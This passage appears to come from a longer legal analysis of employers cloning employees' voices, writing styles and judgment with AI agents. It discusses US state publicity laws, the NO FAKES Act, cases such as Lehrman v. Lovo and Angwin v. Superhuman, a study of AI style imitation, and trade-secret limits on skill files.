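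The laws also differ on which uses need consent. Section 3344 covers only uses on or in a product, or for advertising or selling. Spoken briefings sold to clients are a product that contains the voice, but a clone that only tells colleagues how many days of holiday they have left is probably outside the statute. The ELVIS Act covers more, because it forbids knowingly making someone's voice or likeness available to the public without authorization, even without advertising. It also covers software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A clone for internal use would still usually fall outside the Act, because colleagues are not the public.

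In California, if an employee's photograph or likeness appears only incidentally in the employer's advertisement or publication, the law presumes that the employer did not knowingly use it without consent, unless the employee shows otherwise. This presumption applies to a brochure with staff in the background, but it would not help an employer that builds a product around one employee's face.

A more recent California statute, SB 683, in force since January 2026, lets a person ask a court for a quick order to stop a use that violates section 3344. The defendant then normally has two business days to take the material down. This helps when a clone is already speaking to customers, since damages may come years later. The statute does not add digital replicas to section 3344 or change which uses need consent.

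New York's law for living people dates from 1903 and is stricter about consent, which must be in writing. An employee who only agrees aloud in a meeting has not given up her claim. But she has only a year to sue, which is short if she finds out about the clone long after it was made. In 2026, New York also began requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. That law covers invented people who are not recognisable as any real performer, so it offers little to someone who has been cloned.

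### When a consent clause is void

An employer will often say that the employee agreed to the clone when she signed her contract. In California the answer depends on AB 2602, which has been in force since January 1, 2025, as section 927 of the Labor Code. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services. A clause that permits a digital replica is unenforceable, as far as new performances by the replica are concerned, if it meets all three of these conditions:

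1. The clause allows the company to make and use a replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented her in the required way. A lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document she signed or initialled. A union must have a collective agreement that expressly addresses digital replicas.

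A clause fails only if it meets all of the statute's conditions. Suppose an analyst signs a contract without a lawyer, and it lets her employer "create and use a digital replica of the employee's voice for any purpose". If the replica then takes client calls that she would have taken, the clause fails. It would survive if her lawyer had negotiated it on clear terms, however vague the uses, or if it described the uses properly, even if she had no adviser. The statute therefore protects people from vague clauses they signed without an adviser, but not from a bad bargain that the contract describes precisely.

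A vague clause can also be enforceable if the use fits both the contract and the basic character of the person's recording. An audiobook publisher could probably rely on this exception to fix one mispronounced name in a narrator's recording with a replica, but probably not to have the replica narrate a different book.

The first condition is harder to apply to an office worker than to an actor. If a replica records 200 personalised briefings a day, the employer can argue that no analyst would have done that work in person, so the replica did not replace the analyst it copies. She can reply that she would have recorded some of them. The wording about photography and soundtracks shows that the drafters had entertainers in mind, although the law is not limited to them.

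Voiding the clause removes the employer's permission, but she still needs a publicity claim, such as one under section 3344, to recover damages for the use. The rest of her contract stays in force.

New York has had a nearly identical contract rule since January 1, 2025, and Illinois adopted a similar one in 2024. Tennessee's statute has no equivalent and describes the right in a person's voice as freely assignable. Subject to general contract law, a worker there could sign away the whole right and then need permission to license her own voice.

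### After death

California's section 3344 and New York's sections 50 and 51 protect people only while they are alive. Separate statutes apply after death, and they cover fewer people. California requires the dead person's identity to have had commercial value, and New York covers performers and personalities whose identity was commercially valuable. An ordinary analyst's family would probably have no claim in either state, but in Tennessee anyone's heirs inherit the right.

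AB 1836 extended California's law to digital replicas from January 2025. Anyone who uses a replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in a film, television programme or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. The exceptions include news, parody and documentary uses. New York has regulated replicas of dead performers since 2021 and strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025.

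### How courts have ruled on cloned voices

The most useful American ruling so far is *Lehrman v. Lovo*. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They alleged that the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, and had assured them that the recordings were for research or internal use. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast about AI. According to the complaint, Lovo was selling clones of both actors' voices under invented names.

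In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 to go ahead, along with their claims for breach of contract and under the state's consumer protection laws. The actors could therefore rely on a 1903 statute against a computer-generated voice. The judge dismissed their federal claim for false association. The judge also dismissed the copyright claim over the clones' speech, because a new recording that only imitates a voice does not infringe the copyright in an older one. Part of the copyright claim over the original recordings survived. The judge had to assume that the actors' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Lovo broke the law.

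The actors' contract claim shows how much depends on what a buyer says when it collects recordings. Someone who sells a recording for "internal research" limits what the buyer may do with it. An employee whose company records her calls "for training and quality purposes" could make the same argument, though a court might read "training" more broadly now than it would have ten years ago.

A case decided by the Beijing Internet Court in April 2024 is closer to an employer's position. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company passed them to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice that ended up in an app. The court held that a person's rights in her voice extend to an AI voice if the public can recognize her from its tone, intonation and way of speaking. It also held that owning the copyright did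 not allow the media company to authorize a clone. The court awarded the actor 250,000 yuan.

That reasoning would apply directly to a company that owns years of recorded calls. But it rests on China's Civil Code, which protects voices in the same way as portraits, so an American court would have to reach the same result on a different legal basis.

In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The court found that this violated Lehmann's right of personality, because viewers would connect the voice with him, and awarded him €4,000, the licence fee the YouTuber should have paid. The YouTuber argued that the videos were satire, but they also promoted his online shop, and the satire was not about Lehmann. German law does not require the person to prove fame, though a well-known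 voice makes it easier to show that viewers recognise it.

Lawsuits that began in 2026 against Suno, a service that generates songs from written prompts, extend identity claims to singing voices. These claims are harder to prove than Lehrman's because Lovo offered a particular voice for sale, while a song generator produces a different singer for each request. A singer would need to point to songs in which listeners recognise her, and the company can reply that the user asked for the resemblance. Waits's lawyers did not face that defence because the agency had hired the imitator itself.

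### The NO FAKES Act

Congress may replace part of this patchwork. The Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every individual a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It is the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote parts of the bill before reporting it to the full Senate on June 24.

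The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as the individual. The replica must be embodied in a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission, so the bill does not cover written text, however closely it resembles the person's own. The bill may well cover a voice agent that talks to callers live, since "transmission" is a broad word.

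The bill calls the right a property right but forbids the person to assign it while she is alive. A court could not take it from her in a bankruptcy either. She can only license it, exclusively or not, and a licence has to meet these requirements:

- It is in writing, and the person has signed it herself. The committee removed wording that let a representative sign for a living adult.
- It includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
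- It lasts no more than 10 years. A longer licence would be valid for the first 10.

A licence for someone under 18 can last at most five years, ends when they turn 18, and must be approved by a court. These requirements do not apply if the licence is governed by a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas, but the ban on assignment still applies.

This is stricter than AB 2602, which lets a Californian employer rely on a vague clause if the employee's lawyer negotiated it. A federal licence would need the specific description even then. But the federal rule is also looser, because nobody has to advise the employee. She could sign a properly worded licence on her first day and be bound for ten years.

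A recording made under a licence could stay in use after the licence expires if its terms allow, so an employer could go on selling last year's spoken briefings. New briefings in the employee's voice would seem to need a new licence.

Liability would cover making an unauthorized replica available to the public, and offering the public a product or service designed mainly to produce unauthorized replicas of a specifically identified person. The second rule usually wouldn't cover a general cloning service, but it would cover an unauthorized agent built to speak as one named analyst. In both cases, the defendant must know that the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. Telling listeners that the voice is artificial would be no defence.

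A company that is not an online service would owe $25,000 per work or the actual damages plus its profits from the use, whichever is greater. An individual would owe at least $5,000. An online platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. These sums would matter most to people who aren't famous, because their actual losses are usually small and hard to prove.

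The committee also added a defence for purely accidental resemblance, which applies if the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. The defence would rarely help a company that made the clone from the person's own recordings, because the resemblance would not be accidental.

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but not those that existed on January 2, 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive. California's and New York's contract rules took effect one day before the cut-off, so they should survive too. Later state laws on replicas are at risk, possibly including New York's December 2025 change for dead performers. A person might therefore hold both an existing Tennessee right and a federal right that she cannot assign.

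### The dispute in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, though several senators still had reservations, mostly about free speech (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). They included Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla, who thought the new version was much better but still needed work.

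A day earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had published Mullin (2026), *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, which argues that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, thinks platforms would remove too much because they risk large penalties for leaving material up.

The takedown procedure gives this objection some weight. To have a video removed, a person sends a signed notice with a statement of good-faith belief. To get it back, the uploader must provide a notarized signature, a statement under penalty of perjury and an explanation of why the video is lawful, and must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may still choose not to restore the video, and if it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days. Many people who post a parody of a politician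 will not go to a notary to get it restored.

The sponsors point to the bill's exclusions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, though some have limits and none applies to sexually explicit replicas. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or sends one without considering the exclusions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. These provisions protect an uploader who is willing to sue, but not one who gives up at the notarization step. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) lists OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok among the bill's supporters, along with the actors' union and the major record companies. So the companies most likely to receive the notices do not all share NetChoice's fears.

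On September 30 Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected because he worried that the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-generated images that President Trump often shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. Blackburn answered that the bill threatened no one's speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to work with Blackburn but kept his objection for the time being.

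The dispute has little to do with employers who clone their staff. Cruz's examples all concern satire and politics, and an analyst's synthetic voice reading gas forecasts to paying clients is neither. Cloned employees will still have no federal right until senators settle the argument about parody.

If the agent sends Ines's clients only written briefings, none of these laws helps her, because text contains neither her voice nor her face. If it reads them aloud in her voice, her position depends on where she works. Midler's case would probably not help Ines, who is not widely known. In New York the employer would need her written consent. In California she could sue under section 3344, and she could challenge a vague contract clause under AB 2602 if she signed it without a lawyer. Owning the two hours of recorded calls does not give the employer her consent, although Ines may have weakened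 her case if she created the clone in her own ElevenLabs account and shared it. Under the NO FAKES Act, a single unauthorized spoken briefing could cost the employer $25,000, five times its $5,000 monthly fee, if a court counts its clients as "the public". Winning would let Ines stop the audio and perhaps collect damages, but the employer could go on selling the text.

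## Checking rights in writing style and name

When an agent only writes, the person it is modelled on can rely on rights in her texts and name, but not in her voice or face. Copyright covers her sentences but not her style, and publicity laws cover her name. If the agent writes in her style without copying her sentences or mentioning her, American law gives her very little protection.

### How a court compares two texts

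A copyright owner who sues over an agent's output must prove that the defendant copied from her work and that the output took enough of her expression to be "substantially similar" to it. Expression here means the particular words and, in longer works, the detailed way the parts fit together.

In a dispute between two human writers, copying can be hard to prove because the defendant may never have read the earlier work. Copying by a personalized agent is usually easy to prove because the company's files show which texts the agent was given. The claim is more likely to fail on substantial similarity. Courts word this test in different ways, but they generally set aside whatever copyright does not cover and then consider whether an ordinary reader would think the new text copied from what is left.

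Suppose an analyst wrote this in a 2024 report on natural gas:

> Storage is full and nobody cares. Prices have fallen for nine days because traders have stopped fearing winter, the way a postman stops fearing a dog that has never bitten him. I would buy before the first frost.

Her agent later writes this about shipping:

> Tankers are late and freight rates have risen for four weeks, but buyers are paying little attention. I recommend booking ships before March.

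Both passages open with a blunt statement, then give a number and an everyday comparison, and end with a command. A regular client might recognise her. But these are habits of style, and the longest run of words the passages share is "and nobody cares", which is too short to protect. A court would very probably find no infringement.

The answer could change if the agent wrote that buyers "no longer fear the cold, like a postman who no longer fears a dog that has never bitten him". Changing a few words does not avoid infringement, and the comparison is the most original part of her paragraph. One comparison from a forty-page report might still be too little to infringe, but a briefing that borrowed one from every page likely would.

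Claims that AI output is too similar to someone's work can fail early. A freelance artist claimed that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An employee usually can't sue over the copying of what she wrote at work, because only the copyright owner can sue and that is usually her employer.

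### The experiment with fifty authors

A style can be worth a lot of money even if nobody owns it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well models could imitate an author's style without copying sentences. The study covered 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, three human writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style.

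The 28 human writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They received $75 per passage and had no deadline. Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare the instructions.

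Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. Some chose the better-written one, while others saw a real passage by the author and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

For the second part of the experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought e-books of the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each author's work to write the passages from these descriptions, much as Nicolicioiu and colleagues had done with emails. They excluded the real passages used in the test from the training data.

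| Readers | What they judged | Chose the AI passage when models had only the instructions | Chose the AI passage when the model was also tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | About 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality of writing | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | About 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality of writing | About 57% | 70% |

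Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74 percent of the time, up from about 29 percent (an odds ratio of 0.16) before the tuning. The tuned models won most comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. Authors who had published more did not get better imitations.

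Tuning also made the passages harder to detect as AI writing. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the passages from models that had only the instructions, but 3 percent of those from tuned models. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the first group and none of the second. This seems to be partly because tuning removed clichés, which had put the trained writers off. The tuned passages also overlapped little with the original books, scoring between 0.16 and 0.23 on a measure where identical texts score 1.

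Tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for that many words. The comparison leaves out the work of turning raw output into a publishable book, which could easily cost more than the output.

The experiment is good evidence that a tuned model can imitate an author better than a talented human imitator can. It does not show that readers prefer the machine to the author, because the human passages were imitations too. The most striking results also rest on only 30 short AI passages, one from each tuned model. Weaker evidence points the same way. In a blind New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

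*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with trained writers who were troubled to learn that they had preferred AI writing. Many of them began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of its quality. The paper describes tuning as "style extraction" and acknowledges that copyright does not protect style as such.

### Harm without copying a passage

The tuned models' passages probably infringe nothing, but somebody had to copy the books to tune the models. Whoever did so would probably rely on fair use, which courts judge by weighing four factors. The fourth is the copying's effect on the market for the original work or on its value. Judges have usually looked for a direct substitute, such as a pirated edition. Supporters of the market dilution argument also count works that compete with the original without repeating any of it. They argue that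 if cheap imitations flood the market, the author sells fewer books, and that the imitations could not exist without the copying.

The argument applies only where there was copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland compete with her but do not infringe her copyright. They argue that AI is different because AI systems copy books, while people read them.

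The U.S. Copyright Office accepted the argument in a 2025 report on AI training, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It expected thousands of AI romance novels to reduce sales of human-written ones, and it thought that output similar only in style could also harm an author's market. It warned that fine-tuning usually narrows a model and may bring its purpose closer to that of the original books, which weakens a fair use defence.

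Two federal judges in California disagreed about it within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well and so create competitors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria accepted that a machine-written romance can take the place of a human one. He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors who had sued it had hardly any evidence of dilution. He indicated what future claimants would have to show:

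- that the system can produce competing books now or will soon be able to;
- which markets the authors' books are in, and whether the AI books compete there;
- how much the competition reduces sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow;
- how much smaller the threat would be if developers could not copy the books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think their experiment bears on all four points. It provides the strongest evidence on the first and little on the third, because nobody in it bought anything. Chhabria had guessed that famous authors with loyal readers would lose little and that new writers would suffer most. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because readers liked imitations of well-known authors. But those readers chose between two unsigned passages, whereas someone who buys an Atwood novel probably wants one that Atwood wrote.

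The theory remained unsettled in late 2026, and no federal appeals court seems to have ruled on it in a generative AI case. Copyhype (2026) reports that in July Chhabria refused to let the *Kadrey* authors take an early appeal on whether Meta could lawfully download books from pirate sites. The Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, has ruled against a defunct startup in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in AI cases almost immediately.

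Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that tuning a model on one author's collected works to imitate that author should not be fair use. They think a general model has a better defence because it has many uses that do not threaten any particular writer. Their rule would help a novelist whose books a stranger feeds into an agent, but it would do little for an analyst whose employer owns her reports, since the employer can copy its own texts without relying on fair use.

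### Angwin v. Superhuman

A writer has a much better claim when a company uses her name. In August 2025, Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched a feature called Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how it worked. The software read a customer's draft, picked experts to suit it and displayed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". It then placed comments under her name beside particular passages, for example "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her and a button to insert sample text.

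The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and hundreds of others. Superhuman had not asked Angwin or told her. She found out on March 9, 2026, from a newsletter by Casey Newton, a journalist who had discovered his own name in the product. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (2026), she describes what the tool did to a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' data to Facebook. Under her name, it suggested a new opening about an invented patient called Laura, which could get a reporter who used it fired.

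Angwin sued Superhuman on March 11 in federal court in New York. She brought claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, California's section 3344 and California's common-law right of publicity, with an alternative claim of unjust enrichment. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in Expert Review without consent, with a subclass for New York residents. She puts the amount in dispute above $5 million.

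Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, had announced earlier that day that the company was disabling the feature. He apologised and acknowledged "valid critical feedback", but called the legal claims "without merit", according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He described the suggestions as "inspired by the published work of influential voices" and said that few people had used the feature. In a later podcast interview, he argued that people whose work a product uses should receive attribution, as *Sloppelgängers* reports.

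Attribution is the stronger part of this defence. People may name a writer when they discuss her ideas, and a tool that quoted Angwin's published advice with a link would be hard to object to. Expert Review instead put her name on comments she had never made. The interviewer, Nilay Patel of The Verge, whose own name the tool had used, complained that check marks beside the names made them look official, according to Futurism's *Called Out*. The philosopher John Kaag told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used the names to make AI feedback seem more credible. Kaag had spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, a company that contracts with its experts and credits their words.

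The words "inspired by" may protect Superhuman less in New York than it hopes. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that once a use counts as advertising or trade there, the company is liable unless it has written consent. Low usage and a quick withdrawal should reduce the damages but would not excuse the use. Superhuman's best argument is probably that the names were information about sources and not a use for trade, but that is hard to maintain for a feature it sold by subscription.

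Angwin's nationwide class action looks harder to win than her own claim. According to Schneider, most courts apply the publicity law of the state where the person lives, and most of the experts probably live outside New York and California. Angwin argues that California law should cover them all because Superhuman built the tool at its headquarters there. If the court disagrees, it may have to consider the laws of many states, which would make a single class action less practical.

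Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. As of early December 2026, he does not seem to have ruled on any of the claims.

A British court has decided a similar dispute about a human imitator. In the 1990s the London *Evening Standard* ran a spoof diary by the journalist Peter Bradshaw under the name and photograph of Alan Clark, a politician famous for his real diaries. Clark won in *Clark v. Associated Newspapers* (1998), partly because British copyright law lets people object to being falsely presented as the author of a work. An introduction to each column identified Bradshaw as the writer, but the judge thought the heading would still mislead many readers. An American company that signs an agent's articles with a British writer's name therefore cannot count on small print to protect it in Britain.

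### Naming, evoking and silently copying

Schneider counts more than 30 states with publicity statutes, which apply most clearly to the use of a person's name. They usually require a commercial purpose, so a reviewer can safely call an agent's prose "pure Angwin," but a company risks liability if it sells "advice from Angwin" without her permission. If customers believe she took part, she may also have a federal claim for false endorsement, though such claims are easier to make for someone with a public reputation.

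A company can also evoke a writer without naming her, for example by advertising an agent that "writes like the country's toughest privacy reporter" and letting readers work out who that is. Schneider lists imitating a recognisable writing style among the legal risks for companies, because courts have acted against uses that create an unmistakable association with one person. One such case concerned a robot that Samsung modelled on Vanna White.

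But Vanna White's case depended on visual clues, and no American court seems to have held that prose style alone identifies a person. New York's statute does not cover a way of writing. California's common-law right protects "identity" more broadly, so a writer there has a chance if the company adds her job, her catchphrase or details of her career. In a proposed class action against Suno, Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse the song generator of exploiting their "identifying attributes", according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. If a court accepted that theory, writers could cite the ruling.

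Publicity law does not cover a company that copies a writer's style without using her name or hinting at her identity. She can still sue over any of her sentences the agent repeats, if she owns the copyright, and over unlicensed copying of her texts to build the agent. She may also have a contract or data protection claim, but none of these claims gives her a right in the style itself.

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591) would not change any of this, because its definition of a digital replica covers only voice and visual likeness. Angwin could not have used the bill against Expert Review, which displayed written comments. After the lawsuit began, she called in The New York Times for a broader federal right of publicity that would let everyone control commercial use of their identity.

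### Whether style should stay free

Writers learn by imitating other writers, and genres depend on shared styles. If the first person to write clipped detective prose had owned that style, later novelists would have needed permission to use it. Style is also hard to define well enough for strangers to know what to avoid, because a trait such as putting the conclusion first is common to many analysts.

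Owning a style might not benefit the writer, because rights that people can sell usually end up with publishers, record labels and employers. In the 1980s, Fantasy Records sued John Fogerty, the former singer of Creedence Clearwater Revival, claiming that his new song copied "Run Through the Jungle", which he had written but whose copyright the label owned. A jury cleared him in 1988, but the label would have had a much stronger case if copyright had also covered his style. An employer with a broad assignment clause could likewise claim an analyst's way of writing and object when she used it in her next job.

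The case for protection rests on scale and cost. A human imitator needs talent and time to write each book. When a model can imitate a writer for $81, she may face thousands of competitors made from her work and receive nothing from them. If Chhabria is right, new writers are the most exposed because they have no loyal readers yet.

Chakrabarty and colleagues propose remedies that do not require anyone to own a style. Developers could train general models on books but block non-parodic imitations of individual authors, or courts could make fair use depend on prominent disclosure that a machine wrote the text. They concede that users can evade blocks by rewording their requests. They also cannot say whether disclosure would work, because the readers in their study did not know which passages came from AI.

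Regulating the copying seems better than creating a right in style, because it wouldn't restrict human imitators or give labels and employers a new right to acquire. But it would miss some agents, such as one that works from a style profile containing none of the person's sentences. A rule against using a person's name or unmistakable identity without consent would cover more of what individuals object to, and courts already know how to apply one.

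Ines probably cannot stop her employer from selling unsigned briefings in her style. The employer owns the reports and work emails it copied, so she has no claim over them based on substantial similarity or market dilution. She has more control over the use of her name. If the $5,000 briefings go out as "Ines's weekly view", the employer needs her written consent in New York and her prior consent in California, and calling them "inspired by" her reports would probably not remove the need for consent. If it advertises "the judgment of our senior gas analyst", clients may know exactly whom it means, but she would have a doubtful claim in California and probably none in New York. The employer does not own her style either, so it cannot use copyright to stop her from writing the same way for someone else.

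## When the person leaves and the agent stays

When an analyst changes jobs, she leaves her files with her old employer but takes her judgment with her. A personalized agent complicates this, because the employer may keep an agent that imitates how she makes decisions, or she may take one to a competitor. Judgment is the hardest part of an agent to own, since a way of weighing evidence is not a text, an invention or a voice. Trade secret law is the closest body of law, because courts applying it have long had to separate what a firm owns from what a worker knows.

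### What a worker may take to the next job

A price list, a formula or a file of model weights can be a trade secret if its owner takes care to keep it from competitors, but the general skill and knowledge that a worker has learned and may take to the next job cannot. American statutes do not define the boundary between the two, so judges have worked it out case by case.

In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed a chemist to keep using formulas he had developed for his former employer, a maker of cleaning products. He had spent years there analysing competitors' products and working out similar formulas. He then joined one of the company's customers, which began making the products itself. A trial court ordered them to stop using the formulas, but the Supreme Court reversed the order because the chemist had developed the formulas himself through the ordinary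 use of his skill, and the company had not confided a secret to him.

The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler, a sales manager, had set up his employer's business selling fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left to start a rival business, and several colleagues joined him. They knew the customers' addresses, routes, usual orders and prices. The court held that, once a job ends, the duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity, and that the sales information did not qualify. It considered the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer had stressed that the information was confidential, and how easily it could be separated from what the employee was free to use.

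A worker does not escape these rules by relying on memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington held that a client list can be a trade secret even if the departing employee has only memorized it. Some American courts have gone further and blocked people from taking a new job. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar post at Quaker for about five months. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, and the court doubted that he could make decisions at Quaker without using them. California rejects this approach, and federal trade secret law does not let a judge block a job merely because of what someone knows.

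### Which side a model of someone's judgment falls on

A former employer may keep running an agent modelled on someone who has left. She might argue that the agent contains her general skill, which belongs to her, but the doctrine protecting general skill works mainly as a defence. It stops a firm from suing a worker for using what she learned, but gives her no right to stop the firm from using what it learned from her.

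Her best reply is that the doctrine rests on a bargain. Courts let workers keep their skill so that they can earn a living, and an employer that wanted that skill used to have to keep paying the worker. With an agent, the employer can keep selling an imitation of her judgment after she leaves, while she competes with it for the same clients. This is a good reason to change the law or to read vague consent clauses narrowly, but it gives her no claim under trade secret law today.

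The employee who takes a copy to a rival is in a weaker position, because she has taken a file. An adapter tuned on confidential reports may repeat them, as Jung and An's adapters repeated their training texts, and nobody can instruct it to forget the secret ones. The court's doubt about Redmond applies with more force to a file that has no discretion at all. She can answer, as the chemist could, that ordinary skill does not become secret because somebody wrote it down. That answer may work for parts of a skill file. These invented entries show where a court would probably draw the line:

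| Entry in a gas analyst's skill file | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Put the recommendation before the evidence | General skill |
| Distrust price forecasts beyond two years | General skill |
| After a mild October, give storage figures less weight | General skill, unless it comes from the firm's unpublished research |
| Multiply the storage figure by 0.83, as the firm's own tests suggest | Trade secret, if the firm kept the tests confidential |
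| This client buys whenever the discount passes 4 percent | Trade secret, if the firm kept the client's habits confidential |

She could lawfully write the first two lines again from memory on a new computer, but the last two would remain secret even if she remembered them. An adapter trained on the same material cannot be separated into lines, so separability, the last Faccenda factor, counts against anyone who wants to keep the adapter. An employer that sues must also identify its secret with some precision, and "the way she thinks" would not be precise enough.

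### The Chinese disputes of 2026

Chinese workers and employers have argued about this since spring 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill on March 30. Hou reports that he built it in four hours to preserve the working knowledge that is lost when a colleague leaves. By May 28 the project's gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, though Zhou and colleagues treat such counts as a sign of distribution, not quality.

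The tool can also produce a version that has the person's working methods but not their manner. An employer that runs only this version keeps the methods, which are the most useful part to it, and removes much of what would let the public recognise the person, which weakens a claim based on identity.

Some employers collected data from workers who were still on staff. Workers' Daily describes a Beijing internet company that, in early 2026, required everyone in its core departments to run AI agents and keep feeding the agents records of their work. Other firms ranked workers by how many skills they had, or told them to submit skill files. Outside China, Meta began collecting employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, and employees called the programme an "employee data extraction factory", according to Caixin Global.

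Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, published an "anti-distillation" tool within days of colleague.skill going viral. A worker gives it the skill file that the company has requested. According to ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer* (2026), the software replaces the valuable knowledge in the file with professional-sounding filler, then produces the altered file to submit and a private backup of everything it removed.

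China Daily tested it on advice about feature writing. The original advice was to open with a character in a specific, active scene and let dialogue, mannerisms or a critical decision reveal the wider theme. In the sanitized version, an opening "can take different forms" depending on the effect the writer wants. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while holding back the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment.

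These tools protect general skill reasonably well, but the backup is risky. If the removed passages include client details or internal thresholds, the worker holds a private copy of the employer's secrets. A worker who agreed to write the file as part of her job may also face discipline for submitting filler.

Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after resigning that her old company was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements. Caixin Global reports that she spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report the ads, and that new ones soon replace those that platforms delete. A text agent on an internal server would be even harder to find, and the main obstacle to suing is proving that a company trained a model on one employee's data.

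The lawyers and scholars who commented mostly agreed that the law had a gap, but proposed different ways to fill it. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University thought contracts should settle who owns such skills for now, but called it not entirely reasonable to require staff to package their experience. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law distinguished work data, which a company may own, from the wider abilities an employee builds over years. She suggested that workers might one day share in what companies earn from those abilities. You Yunting, a Shanghai intellectual property lawyer, expected that governments would have to redesign the rules.

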